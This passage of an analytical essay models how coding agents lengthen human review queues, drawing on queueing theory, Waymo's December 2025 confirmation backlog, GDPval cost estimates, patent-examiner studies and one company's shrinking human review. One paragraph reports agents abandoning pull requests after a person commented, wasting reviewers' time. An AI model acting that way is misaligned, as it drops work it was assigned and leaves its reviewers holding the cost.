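| Results that lose value | yes | only if the queue lengthens | remains | lost sales, damage or missed deadlines |

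## How a shortage of reviewers becomes delay

The hypothetical team's changes wait three hours because its reviewers are busy 90% of the time they have for review. More reviewers or fewer changes would shorten the wait, but each review would still take half an hour of a reviewer's time.

Changes wait for review even though the team can check 24 a day and only 21.6 arrive, because arrivals and review times vary. On average, the team can finish a review every 20 minutes, and a new change arrives every 22 minutes. If changes came exactly 22 minutes apart and every review took equally long, none would wait. But three changes may arrive within five minutes, or one may take two hours to check. Reviewers can't use quiet time in the morning to check changes that arrive in the afternoon, so a queue builds up.

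### The waiting formula

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchin recast in 1932, gives the average wait for a "server", meaning a person, team or machine that handles tasks one at a time:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean service time

Here ρ is utilization, and the service time is how long the server takes to complete one task. The term c² measures how much review times vary, and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

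The invented four-person team can be treated as one server that reviews one change every 20 minutes. With c² = 1, the wait at 90% utilization is 0.9/0.1 × 1 × 20, or 180 minutes.

| Utilization | Changes per day | Mean wait, c² = 1 | Mean wait, c² = 4 | Labor per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 20 min | 50 min | 30 min |
| 80% | 19.2 | 1 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min | 30 min |
| 90% | 21.6 | 3 h | 7 h 30 min | 30 min |
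| 95% | 22.8 | 6 h 20 min | 15 h 50 min | 30 min |

With c² = 4, every wait is 2.5 times as long. Ordinary reviews can vary this much. If 19 out of 20 reviews take about 16 minutes and the other one takes nearly five hours, the average is still half an hour and c² is about 4.

The formula follows from Little's law. A new change has to wait for the review in progress and for all the changes ahead of it in the queue. At 90% utilization, the chance that a review is in progress is 90%, and with c² = 1 that review has 20 minutes left on average, so it adds 18 minutes to the wait. Little's law puts 8.1 changes in the queue, and at 20 minutes each they add 162 minutes. The total is 180. In symbols, with W for the wait and S for the mean service time:

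W = ρ × S × (1 + c²)/2 + ρ × W

Solving for W gives the formula. The factor (1 + c²)/2 is there because a change is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. If half of all reviews take 10 minutes and half take 30, three-quarters of the changes that find the team busy arrive during a 30-minute review. On average, the review in progress has 12.5 minutes left, compared with 10 minutes if every review took 20.

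Near full utilization, small changes in review time have large effects on delay. If the invented team's reviewers spent 27 minutes on each change instead of 30, utilization would fall to 81% and the wait to about 77 minutes. If they spent 33 minutes, utilization would rise to 99% and the wait to 36 hours, or four and a half working days. Three extra minutes of review add $5 in labor per change and, if every reviewer takes them, more than 30 hours of delay.

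This may help explain why reviews slowed so much after companies adopted agents. Pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. If the invented team's utilization doubled from 45% to 90%, its wait would grow from 16 minutes to three hours. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests per reviewer rose only about 8%, but the time from submission to merge rose 49%. In the formula, 8% more work would make the wait 49% longer if reviewers were already busy about 78% of the time. But nobody has published the reviewers' utilization at those companies, and the time to merge also includes revisions and repeated rounds of review, so the match may be a coincidence.

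### Nights, bursts and specialists

The formula counts working hours only, so a wait that runs overnight or over a weekend is much longer by the clock.

The formula also assumes that changes arrive at random, independently of one another, but agents that work overnight may deliver 20 changes at 9:00. An approximation that John Kingman published in 1961 replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how much the gaps between arrivals vary. If that measure is 4 and the review times have c² = 1, the wait is again 2.5 times as long as with random arrivals. The approximation works best when utilization is high.

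The most doubtful assumption is that any reviewer can take any change. Suppose that each of the four reviewers is the only one who understands a different quarter of the code, so that there are four queues. Each reviewer can finish six changes a day, or one every 80 minutes, and is 90% busy, so the wait in each queue is 9 × 80 minutes, or 12 working hours. With the same staff and workload as before, changes wait four times as long because one reviewer can have a long queue while another has nothing to do.

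A shared queue may not reduce delay in practice. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, studied 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. About a third went to a group, any member of which could do the review, 63% went to named people, and the rest went to both. After allowing for factors such as the size of the change, the researchers found a negligible difference in time to acceptance between group and individual requests. Changes that went to groups were less likely to cause regressions (faults in features that used to work).

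One explanation, from studies of shared queues elsewhere that Kucera and colleagues cite, is that people work harder on tasks addressed to them and leave shared tasks for colleagues. People who submit changes may also be good at naming a reviewer who has time. Kucera and colleagues' study is observational, and Mozilla's automatic rules can assign reviewers according to which files a change touches, so a "group" may be a small set of specialists. Still, the result suggests that three hours is closer to the invented team's best case than to its typical one, since that figure assumes free reviewers always take the next change.

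### The price of a shorter wait

A company can reduce the delay by paying for more reviewer hours. A fifth reviewer at the invented company adds three hours a day, at a cost of $300. The team can then finish 30 changes a day, or one every 16 minutes. Utilization falls to 72% and the wait falls from 180 minutes to about 41:

0.72/0.28 × 16 minutes ≈ 41 minutes

Each of the 21.6 daily changes is done about 139 minutes sooner, which adds up to 50 hours a day. The hire therefore pays for itself if an hour's delay to one change costs more than $300 ÷ 50, or $6. Further hires save much less:

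| Reviewers | Utilization | Mean wait | Delay saved per day by the last hire | Hire pays if an hour of delay costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 180 min | | |
| 5 | 72% | 41 min | 50 h | $6 |
| 6 | 60% | 20 min | 7.6 h | $39 |
| 7 | 51% | 12 min | 2.8 h | $105 |

In every row, the reviewers together spend 10.8 hours a day reviewing. Each hire adds spare time, which rises from 1.2 hours a day with four reviewers to 4.2 with five. This spare time keeps the wait short, but a manager who looks only at labor will see it as waste and try to remove it. If the reviewers write code in their spare time, the hire costs less than $300 a day, but the next change may then wait while they finish what they are writing.

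The $6 threshold is low, since delaying a fix to the checkout page by an hour easily costs more. Delaying fixes for independent minor bugs may cost nothing, in which case even the fifth reviewer isn't worth hiring. The calculation also assumes the company can find a fifth person who knows the code well enough to review it.

Adding reviewers delays overload only for a limited time if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyzes review work that grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount or not at all. In both cases, the work eventually exceeds capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones overload by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. At the same growth rate, the invented team would be overloaded in about five months, and the fifth reviewer would delay that by another ten. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving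 a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

Naito writes about institutions that can't control how much they receive, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI. A company decides how many agents to run, so it can stop the growth in work, though it then gives up the extra output. If it hires in proportion to its work, its review capacity may also grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, and it avoids the overload as long as hiring keeps up.

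### Faster work and a longer queue

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the waiting formula to show that AI can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average human time per task.

In their model, a team either does a task by hand or checks a draft that an AI has written. The draft takes no human time, but the check does. Some errors escape the check and come back to the same team as rework. The human time for an AI-drafted task is therefore:

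human time = review time + rework time (if an error escapes)

In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand, and the times vary little (c² = 0.10). With AI, the check takes half an hour. An error escapes in 15% of cases, and the stated average of 51 minutes per task implies that each repair takes about two hours and 20 minutes. AI saves nine minutes per task on average. But most tasks now take half an hour while a few take several hours, so c² jumps to 1.25. For a team that supplies one hour of human attention per hour, the formula gives these waits:

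| Tasks arriving per hour | Mean wait, all by hand | Mean wait, all with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min |
| 0.76 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min |
| 0.9 | about 5 h | 3 h 7 min |
| 1.05 | grows without limit | about 8 h |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, the nine extra minutes of waiting cancel the nine minutes saved on the task. A manager who measured only human time per task would report a 15% improvement, but results would arrive no sooner.

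In this example, AI lengthens waits only while the team is less than 76% busy, when waits are short anyway. Above that, the time it saves matters more than the added variation. The threshold depends on how often errors escape and how long they take to repair. If errors escaped a third as often but took three times as long to repair, the average time per task would stay the same, but AI would lengthen waits until the team was more than 90% busy. Using AI for only some of the tasks doesn't help in this model, because if using it for more tasks shortens the wait at all, it does so whatever share of tasks already uses AI. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that this changes once some tasks suit AI better than others.

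### Why busy reviewers check less

The queue also affects how carefully people check. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and then chooses a review time r that keeps this total as low as possible:

total cost = θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr)

K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ is the reviewer's skill, meaning how quickly checking removes risk. θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, which in this model is the delay it causes to everything else in the queue, so θ is high when the queue is long. The reviewer does best to skip any draft with π below θ/(κK) and to spend less time on the others as θ rises.

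One example compares an ordinary period with one in which risky drafts are more common. The riskier drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue and roughly triples θ. The threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error gets about half an hour of checking in the ordinary period and none in the risky one.

The reviewer in the model skips that draft because doing so causes the least harm once delays to other work are counted, not out of laziness or carelessness. But skipping it is best for the organization only if the reviewer weighs delays and failures as the organization would. A reviewer who sees the queue every day and never hears about later failures will skip too many drafts. One who gets blamed for failures may check everything and let the queue grow. Bartolucci and Vivo also note that θ doesn't always have to rise with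 the workload, because shorter reviews free up some time.

If the invented team's reviewers skim and cut three minutes from each review, they save 65 minutes of labor a day and more than halve the wait. But if skimming lets through one more faulty change every two days, and each takes a reviewer two hours to repair, most of the saved labor is lost. The wait could also become longer than before, because occasional two-hour repairs raise c².

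### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team that can't keep up by hand has an endlessly growing queue, so for such a team the variation in task times matters less than the total amount of work. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI can rescue it under two conditions. The review and the expected rework must together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and AI must handle a large enough share of the tasks:

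smallest share = (work by hand − capacity) ÷ (work by hand − work with AI)

All three quantities are in human hours per hour. In the example, when 1.05 tasks arrive per hour, they would take the team 1.05 hours by hand or about 0.89 with AI, so it needs to use AI for roughly a third of its tasks. At 1.15 tasks per hour, it needs AI for 87% of them. Above about 1.18 tasks per hour, the team can't keep up even if it uses AI for every task.

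An agent that writes a change in one minute still fails the condition on human time if checking and repairing the change takes people longer than writing it would have. The invented team has 1.2 spare reviewer hours a day. If its reviewers have to repair faulty changes themselves, at two hours each, the queue stays stable only while repairs average fewer than 0.6 a day, or one for every 36 changes.

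If customers or another department deal with the errors that get past review, the team's own queue looks healthy, and the company may conclude that AI has added capacity when it has only moved work to them.

All of this is theory. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration, treat the team as one server with interchangeable members, and assume that a longer check doesn't make the surviving errors less severe. To test whether AI lengthens waits, a company would have to record the human time each task takes and link any repairs after review back to the task. The records would have to cover a long period, because rare failures that take a long time to repair largely determine c². It would be easier to test whether busy reviewers check less. A company could compare how long reviewers spend on similar changes on busy and quiet days, and the logging tools at Google and Meta already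 measure that time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, has provided a rare public record of what happens when many AI systems request human confirmation at once. A car that stops to wait for an answer is like an agent under blocking review, but the car may also be stopped in an intersection.

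According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The company says the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and that the slow responses in some cases added to the congestion.

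In a timeline for California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected dark traffic signals from about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above their usual level and responses slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

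Hours of normal service followed by a backlog in less than an hour is the pattern the formula would predict for a team that goes from busy to overloaded. But Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the response times, so outsiders can't calculate how busy its staff were.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. That is enough when the cars need help at different times, but during a power cut they all need it at the same time. Reviewers of coding agents could face the same problem if someone announces a security hole in a widely used library and every agent submits an urgent update at once.

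The requests also depended on one another. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. An operator who answered requests in order of arrival could have cleared a car to move while it was still blocked.

An operator probably needs well under a minute to confirm that a car may cross an intersection, so the missing labor would have cost little. Much of the delay fell on people who had nothing to do with Waymo. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. City records don't show whether the car that blocked the ambulance was waiting for a confirmation. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo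 blamed the same surge in requests for the slow answers on the hotline. The effects continued after the service was suspended, with incident reports to SFMTA peaking between 18:00 and 20:00.

Waymo's representatives told the city that the company had improved its staffing for large incidents, but KQED reports that they couldn't say how many people it had added. They were more specific about reducing confirmation requests. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without asking. It had introduced the confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution", and said after the power cut that it was adjusting them to the current size of its fleet.

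## What reviewer hours cost and why they are hard to add

At the invented company, a fifth reviewer costs $300 a day and takes more than two hours off the wait for every change, which looks worth the money. The decision is harder when reviewer hours already make up most of the cost of a change and the only people who could do the extra reviewing are already busy reviewing.

### The price of a review and the price of the work

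The hypothetical team's half-hour review costs $50. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code averaged $856 per developer in April 2026, and developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, so the agent's work cost about $19 per pull request. This estimate is rough because it leaves out other tools and the time developers spent instructing the agent.

The first and last prices in this table are invented, and the $7 is the price of an hour of agent work in the earlier example.

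| Who writes the change | Cost of writing | Cost of review | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, in four hours | $400 | $50 | 11% |
| An agent, at the $19 average | $19 | $50 | 72% |
| An agent, at $7 | $7 | $50 | 88% |
| An agent, at $1 | $1 | $50 | 98% |

Every row includes the same half hour of review, but review's share of the cost rises from a ninth to nearly all of it. When the agent costs $19 a change, halving the review time saves $25 a change, more than the company would save if the agent were free.

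But agents' work became more expensive at the company He and colleagues studied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code spending rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19, and a $50 review would have fallen from 97% to 72% of the combined cost of agent and review. Part of the increase reflects a change of tool, because developers also used Cursor, another coding tool, until February 2026, and He and colleagues have no dollar figures for it. The rest may have paid for stronger models and larger changes. Cheaper models raise review's share only if companies don't respond by buying much more computing for each change.

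Even at $19 per pull request, Claude Code would cost less than the reviewers. A half-hour review of each of those 44.3 pull requests would take about 22 hours of reviewer time per developer per month and cost about $2,200, more than two and a half times the Claude Code bill.

### When an expert checks a model's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the cost estimates, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, worth $361 at median wages. An expert took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's work. The reported ratios imply that GPT-5, the best model in the cost estimates, took about four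 and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents per task.

In their simplest scenario with a reviewer, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need to do the task, and w is the model's win rate, meaning how often graders preferred its work to the professional's. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so its expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The same formula with costs gives about $307. GPT-5 looks 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the expert if review and redoing failed work are left out. When they are included, it is 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. An instant, free model with the same win rate would be only 1.14 times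 faster.

Trying the model first saves time only if the time to run it and review its output (M + R) is less than the win rate times the time the expert needs to do the task (w × H). If we ignore the few minutes the model takes, the win rate has to exceed 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so trying it would have slowed the expert down, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have saved little time.

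The expert could also ask for another attempt after each failure, up to n attempts, before giving up and doing the task alone:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With no limit on attempts, this becomes (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. Nearly all of that time is review, because the expert reads an average of 2.6 attempts before accepting one. The formula assumes that later attempts are no better than the first and take just as long to check. Patwardhan and colleagues think both assumptions understate the speedup, since experts learn to give better instructions and get used to checking the work. Their paper gives no measurements of either effect.

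These results are for 2025 models, and later models presumably win more often. At a win rate of 80%, a single try would make the expert about 2.1 times faster. At 100%, the expert would be about 3.6 times faster and would spend nearly all the remaining time on review.

The win rate is also a strict standard, because work that an employer could have used still counts as a failure if the professional's was better. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losses bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, about 18% of all tasks, a single try with GPT-5 would be 2.2 times faster.

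A reviewer who assigned the task and has only one result to check would probably need less than 109 minutes, since the graders were new to the task and had at least two pieces of work to compare. But reviewers might also take more care than graders, whom nobody would blame for missing a mistake. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. In about 3% of its losses, or just under 2% of all tasks, GPT-5 made a catastrophic mistake, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. An $86 review that reliably caught these mistakes would pay for itself if they cost more than about $4,700 each, even if it caught nothing else.

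### Why a bigger budget adds few hours at first

A price of $100 an hour matters little if no qualified reviewer is available. A reviewer has to know what the system is supposed to do and where it tends to break, and the people who know this are usually already reviewing. He and colleagues cite research which found that the skill of checking and debugging AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. At the company they studied, the number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled.

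The changes that most need review by people who know the code also don't always get it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) split contributors to open-source projects into two halves by code ownership, roughly how much of the code was their work. Merged AI-assisted pull requests from the lower-ownership half received less scrutiny and closed in an average of 0.62 days, compared with 1.03 days for the other half. The lower-ownership contributors may have taken on easier tasks, which would justify a quicker review.

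Training a new reviewer takes time from the current ones. Suppose the invented company's fifth reviewer needs three months to learn the code, and the other four spend a combined half hour a day explaining it. The team then has 11.5 reviewer hours a day instead of 12, and utilization rises from 90% to 94%. By the waiting formula, the average wait climbs from three hours toward five hours and 20 minutes, so hiring lengthens the queue at first. The software engineer Fred Brooks wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

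The company could instead ask its four reviewers to work longer. The earlier calculation, in which they review for six hours a day and check 48 changes, assumes that they read as well in the sixth hour as in the first. Naito argues that they don't, because attention, working memory and vigilance are limited, and fatigue lowers a reviewer's real capacity below what the scheduled hours suggest. He cites earlier research for these limits but doesn't measure them in people who check AI output.

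### Less time for each item

Naito puts the shortage of reviewer hours into one inequality. Thorough review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. With its normal load, the invented team satisfies it. With six agents, V × L is 24 hours, so the team must either leave half the changes unread or give each one 15 minutes.

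Shorter reviews can do damage that is hard to see. Suppose one change in ten has a fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults in 30 minutes but only 50% in 15. With the normal load and 30-minute reviews, they catch 1.7 faults a day and miss 0.4. With six agents and 15-minute reviews, they catch 2.4 and miss 2.4. A manager who counts only the faults caught would see an improvement, although nearly six times as many faults get through.

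The best evidence that less time means weaker review comes from the US patent office, which gives examiners 10% to 15% fewer hours per application with each promotion. The most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that as their time shrank, they scrutinized applications less and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

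IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, across 1.4 million patent applications, examiners at pay grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than examiners at grade 7. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2014 version of the study, in which halving an examiner's review time raised that examiner's grant rate by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points.

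The extra patents that examiners granted after promotion were not as good as the others, which suggests that experience doesn't explain the increase. If examiners had granted more because they had learned to recognize good applications sooner, the extra patents should have been about as good.

Patent review differs from code review in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, so they have more time to cut than a reviewer who spends half an hour. The law also presumes that an application meets the requirements unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it, whereas a code change stays out until someone approves it. In practice this second difference is smaller than it seems, because a code reviewer also has to find a fault before sending a change back, which takes time.

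Patent offices also show that reviewer hours aren't interchangeable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a finding that differences between examiners accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how rigorously patent claims were edited before the grant. A company that hires a fifth reviewer may get much more or much less checking from that person than from the average of the other four.

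### Which changes use up the hours

Reviews that average $50 each can vary widely in cost. In the earlier example with highly variable review times, 19 of the 20 changes took about 16 minutes each to review, at a cost of $27 apiece. The other took nearly five hours and cost about $490, roughly half the labor cost for all 20.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* found that developers merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests on GitHub within a minute of opening, too soon for anyone to have read much in that time. They accepted 68.7% of the rest, and some of these involved long exchanges of comments and revisions.

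Developers merged 42.9% of Codex's pull requests within a minute, compared with 1.0% of Devin's and 0.1% of Copilot's. Codex accounts for about 98% of the merges made that quickly. Codex's users may have read the code before opening the pull request, which GitHub's records wouldn't show.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the same collection. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and the remaining 16% or so had a recorded review by a person. The true share reviewed by people is higher, because some maintainers will have read a change without leaving a comment.

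Pull requests that are demanding to review are partly predictable. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* defines them as the fifth with the most reviews and comments, and trains a model to predict them from information available when a pull request opens, such as its size and the file types it changes. The fifth that the model ranked highest included 69% of the demanding pull requests. The model ranked a demanding pull request above an ordinary one about 96% of the time, but only about 83% of the time in projects it hadn't seen. Comment counts miss time spent reading without commenting, so the demanding fifth may leave out some of the most time-consuming reviews.

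The study also describes agents abandoning pull requests after a person has commented, which wastes the reviewer's time. Its abstract describes failure in such exchanges as frequent, but agents had abandoned only 3.8% of the rejected pull requests that received human feedback.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

If a company reviews only some of an agent's work, its labor cost depends on how well it can identify the work that needs a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of medical records. In one type of audit, the system had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician, and the rest were accepted without review.

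The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right. Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system, aiming five points above the target to be safe, and tested it on the other half.

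Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At $50 per review, 1,000 audits would cost $19,600 in labor with GPT-5.4 and $14,800 with Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5's advantage was that its stated confidence better predicted whether it was right. By the formula, about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, against about 78% of GPT-5.4's. Both arrangements exceeded the target, and Sonnet 5's was more reliable (about 86% against 83%) despite using fewer reviews.

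Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, and no clinician reviewed the cases in this test. The percentages are also shares of cases, not hours. Cases that a system is unsure about are probably harder than average, so reviewing 30% of the cases could take well over 30% of the time needed to review them all.

A target of 76% is also low for medical audits. At a target of 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician, which would save little labor. None of the 16 systems could exceed 90% reliability, because clinicians were assumed to be right 90% of the time and no system's unreviewed verdicts were more accurate than that at any threshold.

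### Whether better agents will need less checking

Many people expect active review time to shrink as agents improve, because reviewers should have fewer mistakes to find and should be able to check work faster when agents attach test results and sources.

Some of the results from Chatrath and colleagues support the first argument. GPT-5.5 was right in 75.7% of cases, about three points more than GPT-5.4, and needed clinicians for 21.3% of cases, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4. But the later GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 73.1% of cases and needed clinicians for 32.5%. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate at 66.4% but needed clinicians for 61.9% and 33.9% of cases. Part of this variation is noise, because some systems state only a few confidence levels and their thresholds overshoot the target. Better accuracy seems to reduce review, but not reliably.

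*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the second argument. The paper examines the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For example, one agent in a simulated software company sent a message to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. A reviewer who received the contradicting evidence along with the finished work might find such a fault in a minute instead of rereading the whole record.

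Wang and colleagues didn't time any reviewers, and an AI model did the annotation. They also studied only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions, and checking each one would use up some of the time saved.

Naito expects more accurate AI output to reduce review work less than people hope. He divides the work on each item into deciding what kind of statement it is, judging whether it holds up, and acting on that judgment. Better accuracy mainly reduces the judging, partly because people who rarely find errors stop looking for them. His argument is stronger for an agent's legal analysis, which may mix facts, inferences and opinions, than for a bug fix, where tests can answer some of the questions. Naito excludes work that a mechanical check can verify.

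Total labor also depends on how much work the agents produce. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. Reviewer hours would have stayed level only if review time per pull request had fallen by two-thirds, for example from half an hour to less than ten minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues did time their experts, so repeating their test with the same tasks and current models would show whether the 109 minutes are falling nearly that fast.

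## Which cost leads organizations to remove review

At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer would have had to work about twice as fast to keep up with the agents. A company in that position often merges changes that nobody has read. It may do so because changes wait too long for a reviewer, or because reading them takes hours that it can't or won't pay for. These two reasons should lead to different choices.

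Labor cost is what leads companies to cut back on human review. A company that wants to spend fewer hours on review, even for work that nobody is waiting for, will review a sample, let software approve some changes, or stop reviewing. A company concerned only about delay can still have people read every change. It can ask reviewers to answer faster, hire more of them, or release changes at once and have people read them afterward.

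| Choice | Delay | Reviewer hours | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers answer sooner | falls | unchanged | delay |
| People read changes after release | disappears | unchanged | delay |
| More reviewers | falls | same per change, plus spare time | delay |
| Fewer agents | falls | fall | labor |
| Sampling, automatic approval or no review | falls | fall | either |

Both costs fall in the last row, so it doesn't show which one led to removing review. The kind of change that goes unreviewed can suggest the reason. If the invented company stops reviewing repairs to its checkout page, which are urgent and risky, it is probably worried about delay. If it stops reviewing tidier versions of internal reports, delay can't be the reason, because nobody was waiting for them. These changes are also the safest to leave unreviewed, which explains why a company would start with them but not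 why it wants to stop reviewing.

The test is harder to apply when a shortage of reviewers causes the delay. Waits grow steeply as reviewers get busier, so a company may cut the hours spent on review purely to shorten the queue. Reviewing changes after release doesn't fix the shortage. With six agents, the invented team falls 24 changes further behind each day, whether or not the changes are already live.

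### A company with a target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told the engineering staff by email to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and it approached the target in April 2026.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold over the same period, these shares alone don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. The table uses them to give rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company opened before the surge.

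| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes in total. They commented on about 1.7 times as many, close to the 1.5-fold growth in the number of reviewers, and approved about three times as many without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers covered much of the difference, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

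This pattern looks mostly like a shortage of labor. As far as the counts show, the company didn't cut its review hours, but it didn't increase them in proportion to the work. The hours are uncertain because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read for 40 minutes or for ten seconds.

Delay did get worse first. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and that figure then fell. For changes that received a substantive review, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall times fell because more changes skipped substantive review, so delay may have been part of the motive, but substantive review itself remained slower than before the surge.

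The target also gave managers little reason to care about waiting. By Little's law, a long but steady wait barely affects how many changes merge in a month, while a shortage of reviewer hours limits that number. A manager judged on that number gains more from merging changes without review than from getting faster reviews.

He et al. designed their study to measure output, not motives. Like Chen and Stratton, they used a difference-in-differences analysis, looking at developers' monthly pull requests before and after each developer started using AI tools. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output per developer about 1.5-fold by April 2026. They describe the decline in human review without estimating how much of it AI caused, because it is a single trend at one company.

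He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The wait for that first review was about 15% longer. They treat this as a correlation because they rely on the company's own label to identify AI-written changes, and labeled changes may be harder in ways that size doesn't capture. They think it understates the delay, because late in the study the company began sending changes through automatic approval, which removed some of the slowest reviews from the data.

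The company saw little obvious harm from reading less. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can miss outages, hidden defects and code that is harder to maintain. They also expect smaller results at other companies, because this one had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

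### Assembled's automatic approvals

Assembled, which sells customer-support software, noticed the problem as a delay in review. In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026), the company's co-founder and technology chief, writes that engineers told him they felt much faster with coding agents, but the company was merging only slightly more changes. The median time to a first review had risen from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026, and some engineers had dozens of changes waiting.

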